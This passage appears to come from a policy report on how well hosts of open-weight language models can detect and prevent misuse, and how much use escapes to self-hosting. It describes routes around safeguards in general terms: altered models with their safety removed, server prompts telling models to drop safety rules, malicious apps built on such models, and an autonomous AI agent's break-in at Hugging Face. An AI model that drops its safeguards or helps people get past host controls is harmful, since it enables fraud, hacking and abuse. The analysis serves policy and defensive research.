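A host that stored scores without text could still do much of its monitoring. In the earlier example, ordinary accounts collected about two flags in a month and abusive ones about 21, and the host needed only those counts to tell them apart. A host that couldn't review the text could raise its threshold from ten flags to fourteen. Almost no ordinary account would then reach it by chance, while nearly every abusive one still would.

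The crime novelist is harder to deal with. If the classifier flags one in ten of the novelist's 200 requests, the novelist has 20 flags, almost as many as the abuser, and the host can't tell the two apart without the text. The host can ask the customer for an explanation, as Amazon does with Nova Forge, or insist on human review of future requests, as Microsoft may do with customers who have opted out of it. Either step warns an abuser, who can close the account before the host has any proof.

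Identity checks don't depend on prompts, and they make it harder for someone whose account a host has closed to open another. Google already offers some Claude models under Anthropic's verification programme for cyber work. Such checks don't help much against someone using a stolen account. The thief in Dragos's largest case used the stolen Amazon keys to try to enable hosted models on Bedrock and create new keys for them. If the accounts had belonged to real companies, a know-your-customer check would have approved the victims, and the thief would have used the models in their names. A sudden jump in traffic from a new location would have been a better clue.

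Volume may become more informative as people get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, because a host could count the extra tokens even if it couldn't read them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this extra work narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models, and proposes governing cloud deployment as one response. However, the increase in tokens can be modest. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, a difference that wouldn't stand out among customers of very different sizes. Traffic patterns are therefore best suited to finding large-scale misuse, such as a spam operation, and could miss someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent and may need only a handful of requests.

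## How much open-weight use passes through hosts?

Nobody measures all the use of open-weight models. Hosts and routers count the tokens they handle because they bill for them, but no comparable count exists for models run on a company's own servers or a student's laptop. Any estimate of the hosted share has to compare fairly good figures for hosted use with indirect evidence of self-hosting.

For enforcement, the useful number is the share of open-weight use that goes through hosts:

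Hosted share = hosted open-weight use ÷ (hosted open-weight use + self-hosted open-weight use)

Most published figures measure the share of hosted traffic that comes from open-weight models, not the share of open-weight use that passes through hosts. Suppose hosts handle 100 tokens, 30 of them from open-weight models, while people generate another 270 open-weight tokens on their own machines. Open-weight models then make up 30% of hosted traffic, but only 10% of open-weight use passes through hosts.

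The answer also depends on what one counts. Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. Open-weight models look less important when measured by spending than by tokens, because they are cheap. Download counts include copies that nobody runs. Counts of organisations or users give heavy and light users equal weight. If a firm tests Llama on one laptop and runs its whole customer service on Fireworks, a survey could list it as self-hosting even though nearly all its tokens go through a host.

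### What the routers count

The largest public dataset comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, counting both prompts and answers. Open models, defined as those with public weights, grew to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Over the 13 months to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and those from elsewhere 13.7%. DeepSeek's models accounted for 14.37 trillion tokens in that time, Qwen for 5.59 trillion and Llama for 3.96 trillion.

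Miller puts OpenRouter's traffic in November 2026 at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so it handles as many tokens in four days as the whole study covered. The open-weight share has also grown. In a 2026 snapshot, the venture investor Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to either an open or a closed model.

OpenRouter seems unlikely to be representative of how people use language models, though Aubakirova and colleagues say it is. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that surveys American businesses, put the open-source share of enterprise use at 11% in late 2025, when the share on OpenRouter was about a third. The Menlo figure is taken here from Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically generated compilation, so it deserves some caution. But a gap that size is easy to believe, because companies use a router largely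 to switch models easily, and companies that use one are probably quicker than most to try a cheap new model.

The OpenRouter figure has also spread under other organizations' names. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage". Carey (2026) explains in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla's report drew on OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, so this is probably the same figure and not a second measurement. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites the Mozilla report for a share of 20%, a difference that nobody explains.

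Vercel, which runs web applications for other companies, publishes a monthly index of traffic on its router, AI Gateway. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June. Those tokens accounted for less than 4% of customers' spending, so an open-weight token cost less than a seventh of the average. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share had reached 62% by August 22, but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

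Vercel's open-weight volume figures count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel rightly calls this conservative, since it leaves out every open-weight model run by someone other than its developer, such as Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks or Llama on Amazon. The tokens in the 29% therefore went to the developers' own services. DeepSeek alone supplied 22.6% of all tokens on the gateway, more than three quarters of the open-weight total. If Vercel used the same method in August, the jump to 62% mostly reflects more traffic to companies in China and is little evidence of how much use passes through Amazon, Microsoft or Together AI.

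A share that multiplies more than fivefold in four months could easily fall again. Vercel routes tens of trillions of tokens a month, a volume OpenRouter now handles in a few days, so the index could change substantially if a few large customers switched models.

Traffic data from OpenRouter and Vercel can't show how much open-weight use is self-hosted. Every open-weight token these routers carry is served by a host, so the hosted share of their open-weight traffic is 100% no matter how common self-hosting is.

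### What the hosts report

Specialist hosts publish their volumes when they raise money. In July 2026, Fireworks reported in *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At its previous funding round, about a year earlier, it was serving 15 trillion a day, according to a company press release (Fireworks, 2026).

Fireworks adds that more than 95% of its tokens come from models that customers have specialised with their own data. The typical token therefore comes from something like Cursor's Composer 2, an open-weight model that a customer has trained further, rather than a standard copy of Llama that anyone could download and test. Fireworks doesn't say how many of these models run as dedicated deployments, where a host often sees or filters less. The number of tokens that pass through a host is thus an upper limit on the number it can police.

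Two accounts of Together AI's growth differ on both the period and the final volume. Constellation Research reports that the company's traffic grew from roughly 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months, an increase of over 13,000 times. According to PulseAugur's *Together AI scales inference to 300T tokens per month*, the company's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, wrote on X "30B -> 300T tokens per month YoY", and the company reposted it. The higher volume may be a later figure.

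The main problem is the starting volume in Constellation Research's article, which would date from November 2025, nine months before publication. According to *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025), Prakash said in September 2025 that Together AI was processing 2 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 trillion a month, or 2,000 times the supposed starting volume, and Together AI should have been processing at least that much by November.

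The company's revenue supports the same conclusion. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that revenue reached about $618 million a year at the end of 2025 after growing 375% in twelve months, which implies about $130 million a year at the end of 2024. At a dollar per million tokens, 30 billion tokens a month would bring in $30,000 a month. Together AI also rents out processors, so not all of its revenue came from tokens. But 30 billion tokens a month is less than the small host Phala received from OpenRouter in a single day before its removal.

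A starting figure of 30 trillion would fit the other evidence much better, and the "B" may be a slip. Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) does not repeat the claim. It mentions thousands of customers and calls the company one of the world's largest producers of AI tokens, but gives no volume. The company's press release for the same funding round, quoted in PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $800 Million to Scale Cheaper Open-Source Models*, says the industry's use of open-source models tripled in twelve months, which is close to Fireworks' growth.

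The end point of 400 trillion tokens a month is easier to accept. That is about 13 trillion a day, a third of what Fireworks reports. The company serving those tokens has similar revenue to Fireworks but earns part of it by renting out processors.

The large clouds publish bigger totals that are less useful here. Amazon served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire history before that, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), and Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month across all its products in July 2025. Neither figure separates open-weight models from closed ones. Microsoft's Foundry handled 50 trillion tokens in one month in early 2025, or about 1.7 trillion a day. Tunguz misread this as 1.7 trillion a month, so his table shows Google handling 574 times as many tokens as Foundry instead of about 20 times as many.

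Tunguz also estimated that 1% to 3% of all AI inference ran on open-weight models in September 2025. He labels some of his inputs "estimates from thin air", but the larger problem is that he counted as open only the 1.65 trillion tokens a day he attributed to Google's open models. His assumed world total of 88 trillion tokens a day also included 12 trillion from Together AI and five similar companies. If those are open-weight tokens too, his own assumptions give about 15%.

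### The same token, counted twice

Adding these volumes together may not give a reliable total. The sum would be about 70 trillion tokens a day, with 40 trillion from Fireworks, 13 trillion from Together AI and about 17 trillion from OpenRouter. The OpenRouter figure assumes that 69.1% of its current traffic comes from open-weight models.

Adding up every company's token count would give too high a total, because OpenRouter runs no models. When it passes a request to Fireworks, both companies count it. Most of Phala's business also appeared in OpenRouter's figures. Hugging Face adds another layer of double counting now that OpenRouter powers inference there, as does any host that quietly forwards requests, as Novita did with some MiniMax traffic. No one publishes the size of the overlap. It is safest to add only the figures from companies that run models, which gives about 53 trillion tokens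 a day for Fireworks and Together AI in mid-2026.

A host can also count the same text many times. Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* notes that an agent resends the full session to the model at every turn. If an agent takes 20 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the session contains 20,000 tokens of text, but the host counts 1,000 at the first turn, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 210,000. Part of the growth in hosted tokens must therefore come from people switching from chatbots to agents, rather than from more people using open-weight models. Agents on laptops resend their sessions too, so this inflates both local and hosted token counts, though presumably the hosted count more, because companies run agents on a large scale through hosts.

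### What self-hosting leaves behind

Someone who runs a model privately may leave only a download on record. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from its library in the past year, and that the share of independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, "at times accounting for more than half of total usage". Hugging Face is treating downloads as usage here, but they are a poor measure of it. An automated test may download the same file every night and discard it, while a host can download DeepSeek's weights once and serve trillions of tokens from them. Download counts therefore miss most of the difference between light and heavy use. They also can't separate hosted use from self-hosting, because hosts download models too.

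About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative. Derivatives are a somewhat better sign of serious interest than downloads, since making one takes some work. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models built on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Many may have no users besides their makers.

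OpenRouter's study reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, objects that router data systematically misses the models people are most likely to run at home. It says developers design models of this size to run on ordinary graphics cards and even ordinary processors, through free programs such as Ollama, llamafile and LM Studio. OpenRouter doesn't record that local use, so the decline in its data could mean that people have stopped using small models or that they now run them on their own computers.

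The objection is valid but limited. Mozilla.ai calls wide private use of small models "highly probable" but offers no figures of its own. It also has a commercial interest in the point, since it sells a service that tracks both local and hosted use.

The best direct evidence comes from Ollama installations accidentally exposed to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone online. It has no built-in password protection, although users have requested it since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). So anyone who scans the internet can find these machines and see which models they hold.

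SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes such a scan, which the security company ran with Censys, a firm that maps the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings, and about 5,000 of those servers were online 87% of the time.

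The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and smaller sizes were nearly as common. Nearly three quarters of the model files were in formats that compress each weight to four bits, which reduces the memory a model needs but somewhat lowers its quality. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three families by every count the researchers used. These findings support Mozilla.ai's view, because these are the models whose use is declining on OpenRouter.

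SentinelLABS found 32% of the exposed servers on the networks of very large cloud companies, which rent out the machines and could at least close a customer's account. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and the researchers couldn't classify 16%.

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to over 300,000:

| Count | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | Cisco Talos, using the search engine Shodan | September 2025 |
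| 10,600 | Censys, in a separate search | Undated |
| 12,269 | LeakIX | February 2026 |
| Over 25,000 | insecurestack, repeating Cisco's search | April 2026 |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | January 2026 |
| Over 300,000 | ThaiCERT | Undated |

Much of the difference between these counts comes from the method. SentinelLABS counted every server it saw over almost ten months, even those that appeared only once, and a home connection that changed its address could probably be counted several times. Censys' *Ollama Drama* and LeakIX report much smaller numbers, closer to how many servers are exposed at a given moment. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* attributes some, but not all, of the increase since Cisco's search to better indexing by Shodan. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* repeats a news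 report about a security flaw. SentinelLABS's persistent core of 23,000 is in the same range as the recent snapshots, so it is probably the best estimate of how many exposed servers are running on an ordinary day.

### A rough sum

Nobody has measured how much text these servers could produce, so the calculation below relies on assumptions for everything except the number of servers and Fireworks' volume, which come from published sources. It assumes that each server generates 50 tokens a second, a reasonable speed for a small compressed model on a good home graphics card. It also includes prompt tokens, assumed to be ten for each token generated, because OpenRouter counts prompts as well as answers and Fireworks presumably does the same.

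| | Moderate case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in use each day | 23,000 | 175,108 |
| Hours of writing per day | 2 | 24 |
| Tokens written per server | 360,000 | 4.32 million |
| Tokens read and written per server | 3.96 million | 47.5 million |
| Total per day | 91 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| Compared with Fireworks' 40 trillion | 0.2% | 21% |

In the moderate case, all the exposed servers together handle about as many tokens as OpenRouter sent to Phala on a slightly busier than usual day. The extreme case makes the impossible assumption that every server that appeared even once was generating tokens nonstop, and the total is still only a fifth of one host's volume.

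Exposed servers are a small and unrepresentative sample of self-hosting, since most people who install Ollama presumably never change the setting that exposes it. A more informative approach is to calculate how many private machines would match the hosts' token volume. At 3.96 million tokens a day each, about 10 million computers would equal Fireworks, and about 13 million would equal Fireworks and Together AI combined. That many people may well have tried a local model. It seems much less likely that so many use one for two solid hours of writing every day, but no published count rules it out.

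Private company clusters could change the answer more easily. A bank or carmaker running Qwen on a few hundred of its own data-centre processors can handle as much text as a great many laptops, and no scan will find it if its network is properly closed. Nothing technical prevents a single very large company from matching Fireworks's token volume. In July 2025, Google was already processing 33 trillion tokens a day for its own products and customers, though probably mostly with closed models.

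The sum also leaves out most use in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers serve their own models there through apps and paid services. Counting them as hosts would raise the hosted share, but American and European hosts would still have no control over that use. Counting Chinese companies that run the same models privately would lower the share. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* puts adoption of open models in Greater China at 89% of the developers surveyed, so the amounts of hosted and private use left out could both be very large.

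Hosts therefore probably handle most open-weight tokens, at least outside China. The volume at Fireworks and Together AI alone makes this likely, even without counting open-weight models on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If this is wrong, the most likely reason is heavy use inside large companies that outsiders cannot see.

### Organisations and people

Counting organisations would probably make hosts look less dominant. Several surveys show that most organisations working with AI use open models in some way, but the published results don't show who runs the models for them. According to Keenable's compilation, 76% of companies using language models on Databricks' platform had chosen at least one open-source model in the year to March 2024, often alongside closed ones. The compilation also reports that 63% of organisations in a survey by McKinsey and two foundations used an open-source model.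 That survey covered more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, according to McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*.

These results don't contradict Menlo Ventures' 11%, because they count adopters, while the 11% measures open-source models' share of use. A company that sends a tenth of its work to Llama and the rest to Claude still counts as one adopter.

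The closest evidence on who runs open-weight models comes from SlashData, which worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, and 51% of that group had them in production, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. The equivalent figure for closed models is about 45%.

Developers using open models complained most about deployment, scaling, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and rarely about the models themselves. A managed API handles most of these problems, so many of these developers must be running models themselves, or trying to. The difficulties may help explain why so many never reach production. If so, self-hosting would be common among organisations that experiment and less common among those with heavy traffic.

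Constellation Research hypothesizes that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting. Vercel's index offers mild support, as roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June 2026. That figure counts all open-weight models, regardless of who served them. But Vercel's customers have already chosen to buy AI through a gateway, and a company that runs everything in its own data centre has no reason to appear in the index.

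Many organisations surely use hosted models and also run open-weight models privately. A hospital might process patient records with a private copy of Qwen and use a hosted model for its website. The host's rules then cover only part of the organisation's work, and the part they miss may well be more sensitive.

Most individuals' use of open-weight models probably goes through hosts, because most of it happens inside applications that somebody else built. Cursor alone, with more than a million daily users, could have served a hosted open-weight model to several times as many people as there were servers in the SentinelLABS scan. Few of those people would have reported using an open-weight model in a survey, because Cursor hadn't told them they were using one.

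People who deliberately choose an open-weight model and where to run it are a much smaller and different group. Some want a low price and go to OpenRouter. Others want privacy or a model without restrictions, and have good reason to run it on their own machines. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that told the model to drop its safety rules, though it could see only the instructions that servers disclosed. Neither the routers' token counts nor the developer surveys show how this group divides between hosts and private machines.

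## What lies outside the hosts' reach, and does misuse move there?

A host can stop only the misuse that runs on its servers. If Microsoft closes someone's account, that person can download the same Llama weights that evening and carry on, provided they have a machine that can run them. This displacement of misuse from policed routes to unpoliced ones is the main objection to relying on hosts. How much misuse moves depends on how easy the other routes are and who is willing to take them.

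### The routes around a host

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware escapes every control in the earlier sections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers lose in that case. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Developers can't trace a harmful output to the person who produced it or make anyone install a corrected version, whereas a host can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. A host can also label all the text and images it serves as AI-made, while a private user can leave the labels out.

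Rented compute is a partial exception, because the landlord can close an account when someone complains about it, even without seeing any prompts.

A host in another country can filter and monitor as well as an American one, but American customers, regulators and police have less influence over whether it does. Much of the open-weight traffic on Vercel's router already goes to Chinese developers' own services. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, often in different countries, which makes it harder to find anyone responsible for the version that caused harm.

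Some hosts could enforce rules but instead advertise models that don't refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the software built on them, describes a commercial host that commissioned such a model and sells it alongside mainstream closed models. Novelists and security testers have lawful reasons to buy it, but a customer whom a stricter host has just turned away also has a reason to buy it and can switch in a few minutes.

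### What it takes to run a model privately

The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. A model's weights need roughly this much:

Memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs about 13.5 GB by this formula. The actual file for Qwen3.6 27B is 15 GB, because some parts of a model don't compress well. Long prompts need extra memory.

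| Model | Weights | Hardware that can run it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | A good laptop | About $5,000 for a high-end laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63 GB | A server with one 80 GB data-centre processor, or a top laptop with 128 GB of memory | About $8 an hour for the server, at Microsoft's H100 price |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | A server with eight of the newest processors | From about $42 an hour |

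The laptop price comes from Tunguz, who found that an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran in 12 GB of memory. The Kimi K3 price is the lowest that Spheron, which rents out processors, lists for the compressed model.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a good test of whether size keeps a model on hosted machines. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes close to the best closed models of that summer. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0% for Claude Fable 5.

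People who have run Kimi K3 have needed only one or two servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, recommends a single server with eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X processors. AMD (2026) loaded the model on one such server and ran it through a full set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Older H200 processors require two servers, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026). A Mozilla report gave a much higher minimum of eight servers with eight processors each, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. At Microsoft's price for H100s, those 64 processors would cost about $500 an hour.

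The figure of 64 probably comes from Moonshot's advice for production. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors but has published no minimum. A company needs a cluster that size to answer thousands of customers quickly, whereas someone misusing the model needs to serve only one person.

That person could even do without the special processors. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, calculates that K3 could run from a server's ordinary memory at no more than 11 tokens a second, and would in practice be much slower. It considers that speed useless for an agent but fine for jobs left to run overnight.

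Tse and colleagues argue that the cost and skill needed to serve the largest open-weight models concentrate their misuse among well-resourced actors. But at Spheron's price, running K3 for a 40-hour week costs about $1,670, which would deter a teenager and most petty fraudsters but hardly an organised criminal group. K3's size keeps it in data centres for now, but customers can avoid hosts that can read their prompts by renting a bare server.

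### How long does size help?

Smaller models catch up quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The top score among these models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, ran on the laptop at 40 to 60 tokens a second. Tunguz has since reported a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, one point above GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size.

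In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) describes an even sharper jump on a small test of coding-agent work. The models that ran comfortably on Couch's laptop four months earlier all scored 0%, while two new ones scored 90%, within the range of the closed models tested.

Compression helps too, though less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 H200 processors as the smallest practical setup for Kimi K2 with eight-bit weights. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight for a later version with four-bit weights. The version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits on the MacBook is compressed further, to an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter. At that rate Kimi K3 would still need about 790 GB, more than six times the laptop's memory. K3 itself won't run on a laptop soon, so the question is when a smaller model will be able to do what K3 does.

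The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, a home computer should be able to run a model as good as K3 in the first half of 2027. K3's size would then have kept that level of capability in data centres for less than a year.

This estimate may be too short for some kinds of misuse. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag could be longer. The laptop scores also come from uncompressed copies, and compression usually lowers scores by a point or more. Small models also memorise fewer facts, and Tunguz thinks they compensate by reasoning at greater length. Longer reasoning works well for writing code or a persuasive email, but it should work less well where the obstacle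 is obscure technical knowledge, as in biology.

But a user can supply knowledge that a model lacks. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer from The Counterfactual, describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological risks from a model's training data. The model then did little better than chance on questions about the subject, and retraining it on such text still left it well behind an unfiltered model. It could use the information, however, when someone put it in the prompt.

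### A formula for what hosts prevent

The effect of enforcement by hosts depends on where misuse takes place, how often hosts stop it there, and how much of it then succeeds by another route:

Misuse prevented = Σ (share of misuse on a route × chance the host stops it) − misuse that moves elsewhere and succeeds

The table works this out for two cases, using the four routes from the start of the report. In the middle column, misuse follows roughly the same routes as ordinary use, most of which probably goes through hosts. In the last column, most misuse is self-hosted. All the inputs are invented for illustration, including the share of misuse that succeeds elsewhere after hosts stop it. That share is 30% in the middle column and 70% in the last, since people who already prefer private machines should find it easier to move.

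| Route | Chance the host stops it | Share of misuse, if like ordinary use | Share of misuse, if mostly self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed API | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| Dedicated deployment | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Rented compute | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Own hardware | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| **Stopped at first** | | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| **Moves and succeeds** | | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| **Prevented** | | 20.7% | 2.1% |

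The same filters and monitoring prevent about 20% of misuse if offenders behave like other customers, but only about 2% in the self-hosted case. Most of the difference comes from where misuse starts. Even if only 30% moved in the self-hosted case, hosts would prevent just 4.8%. Making managed APIs twice as good at catching misuse would raise the results to about 40% and 4%, so better enforcement would prevent far more misuse in the first case.

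Hosts also influence how much misuse moves. If Microsoft blocks a request and another host serves the same model unfiltered, the offender needs only a new account. If every convenient host blocks it, the offender has to find a machine and learn to run the model. Even an excellent filter may therefore prevent very little if only one host uses it, but it could prevent a lot if all the large hosts do.

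The formula assumes that hosts prevent no harm when misuse moves elsewhere, which is a little harsh. An offender who switches from Kimi K3 on a host to a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop gets a weaker tool and may do less harm with it. The formula also counts every incident equally, so one phishing email weighs as much as an attempt to make a pathogen. The disagreement over hosts is largely about how much weight different incidents should get.

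### Do offenders take the easy route?

People who think friction matters argue that most offenders are ordinary people who act on impulse, have limited skill and give up easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Professional developers in SlashData's survey complained mostly about deploying and maintaining open models, and there is no reason to think a romance fraudster finds it easier. Situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology, holds that people commit a crime less often when it takes more work, even if a determined person could still manage it. On this view, a host's filter only has to take more effort to avoid than the offence seems worth.

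The opposing argument is that hosts stop amateurs and annoy lawful customers but miss the few people who could do the most damage. Someone planning a biological attack has an especially strong reason to keep prompts off a company's servers, and plenty of patience. Such a person may go straight to a private machine and never give a host anything to detect. This takes less skill than it might seem, because other people have already removed the safeguards from some models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about highly motivated users.

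Both arguments could well be right about different crimes. The harm from fraud and harassment is the sum of many small offences, so preventing a fifth of them would be a real achievement. With weapons, nearly all the expected harm comes from a handful of people, so the last column of the table is probably more accurate. A host could still catch some of them, because people who want to do such harm are often careless.

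### Documented cases

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens with a case that emerged in September 2026, in which someone had used Claude "in ways that could support" biological weapons work. Claude is a closed model and one of the most closely monitored options available, so the case doesn't fit the idea that dangerous users are the first to leave monitored services. A single case can't show how common this is. Documented cases will mostly involve hosted models regardless of which models offenders use most, because companies find misuse where they look for it.

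The clearest documented example of displacement involves defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, using leading models through commercial APIs. The requests failed because the providers' safeguards treated the attack commands in them as attempts to get help with hacking. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself. Hugging Face now recommends keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted private model ready for work that the safeguards block.

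An attacker with similar skills could presumably have switched just as easily. But Hugging Face's engineers know more about running models than almost anyone, so their experience is weak evidence about ordinary offenders. The intruder itself used neither a normal host nor downloaded weights. OpenAI linked the break-in to its internal hacking tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards.

Offenders can also keep using hosted models by switching accounts, as the thief with Dragos's Amazon keys tried to do. Stolen credentials let an offender use a powerful model under someone else's name without paying, which some will prefer to buying a graphics card.

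10a Labs has the broadest evidence on self-hosting. It searched GitHub for applications built on models without safeguards and found about 1,600. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious (designed for hacking, fraud or similar purposes) and the rest as ambiguous. More than 40% mentioned a popular program for running models locally. About a hundred connected to a messaging app, through which one person with some skill can offer a private model to many people without any.

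These are counts of published software, not crimes. An AI model classified the applications, and most seem to have had little attention, with an average of about seven "stars" (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Serious criminals would also be unlikely to publish their tools on GitHub.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month in late 2025. The rise began before a surge in the supply of altered models, and 10a Labs found that it followed improvements that made them easier to install and run. Even people who deliberately seek out models without safeguards apparently choose the easiest option, which supports the case for friction. But that option is increasingly to run the model on their own computer, which is outside the hosts' reach.

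### Sexual imagery

Image abuse shows more clearly what happens when private use is cheap. Image generators are much smaller than the leading language models, and people have been running open ones at home for years. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The lead authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

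Private use is large. Offenders adapt general image models with small add-on files, which people can make on consumer hardware and share separately from the model. One study that Mai and colleagues cite found that public platforms hosted about 35,000 of these files that could produce sexual images of particular people without their consent. Researchers have to track private use through download counts, public descriptions and images that surface later, and they lose these clues when offenders move to private forums.

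Yet websites that "undress" people in photographs attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month, according to another study in the review. Not all visitors are offenders, and a count of people can't be compared directly with a count of files. But every visitor could in principle have used free software at home, and many evidently prefer a website that does the work for them. This is the best evidence here that most offenders care more about convenience than secrecy.

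The evidence on displacement between services is less encouraging. Researchers tried to make nude face swaps with 155 online face-swap services, and 70% complied. Someone refused by one service would have found one that complied within a few attempts. Enforcement would have to reach most of these services, or the companies that supply their servers and process their payments, to reduce this abuse much.

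The victims have also changed. In a study of one anonymous forum, 55.8% of targets weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Targets now often belong to the user's own social circle, so many offenders are presumably classmates, colleagues and former partners, the sort of people friction should deter.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. A single image can cause harm by itself, but fraud and hacking take many steps and benefit from a stronger model, so hosted language models should keep more of their appeal to people who misuse them. But if a model that runs on a laptop is good enough for a particular crime, the barrier to leaving hosts is already as low as it is for images.

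### What repositories can take down

Most people who run a model privately get it from a repository such as Hugging Face. A repository can delete a model, close an uploader's account, or require contact details before a download, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues describe release as a one-way decision, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one.

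10a Labs counted about 3,500 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and found that other people had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, usually to make it run on ordinary computers. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

The copying is also concentrated, which gives repositories some leverage. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged versions. One of them, which made roughly a tenth, has disappeared from Hugging Face with its models since 10a Labs collected the data. Others can take over because much of the work is automated, but they would need time to rebuild a catalogue that people know and trust.

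Repositories also struggle to decide what to delete. A model's name may not show what it does, and testing whether it makes illegal images can mean creating them. Mai and colleagues describe experimental methods that inspect a model's internals instead. These can flag add-ons made for a category of abuse, but don't yet reliably identify one made to depict a particular victim. Methods for recognising an altered copy of a known model are also unreliable, so a repository can't block repeat uploads as easily as a social network blocks a known image.

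Takedowns therefore do little to stop people who already have the weights, but more to stop people who look for them later. Since the growth in these applications followed ease of installation, removing altered models from the most convenient catalogues would probably cut casual use noticeably, even if every file stayed available elsewhere.

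## Should the law make hosts answer for how open-weight models are used?

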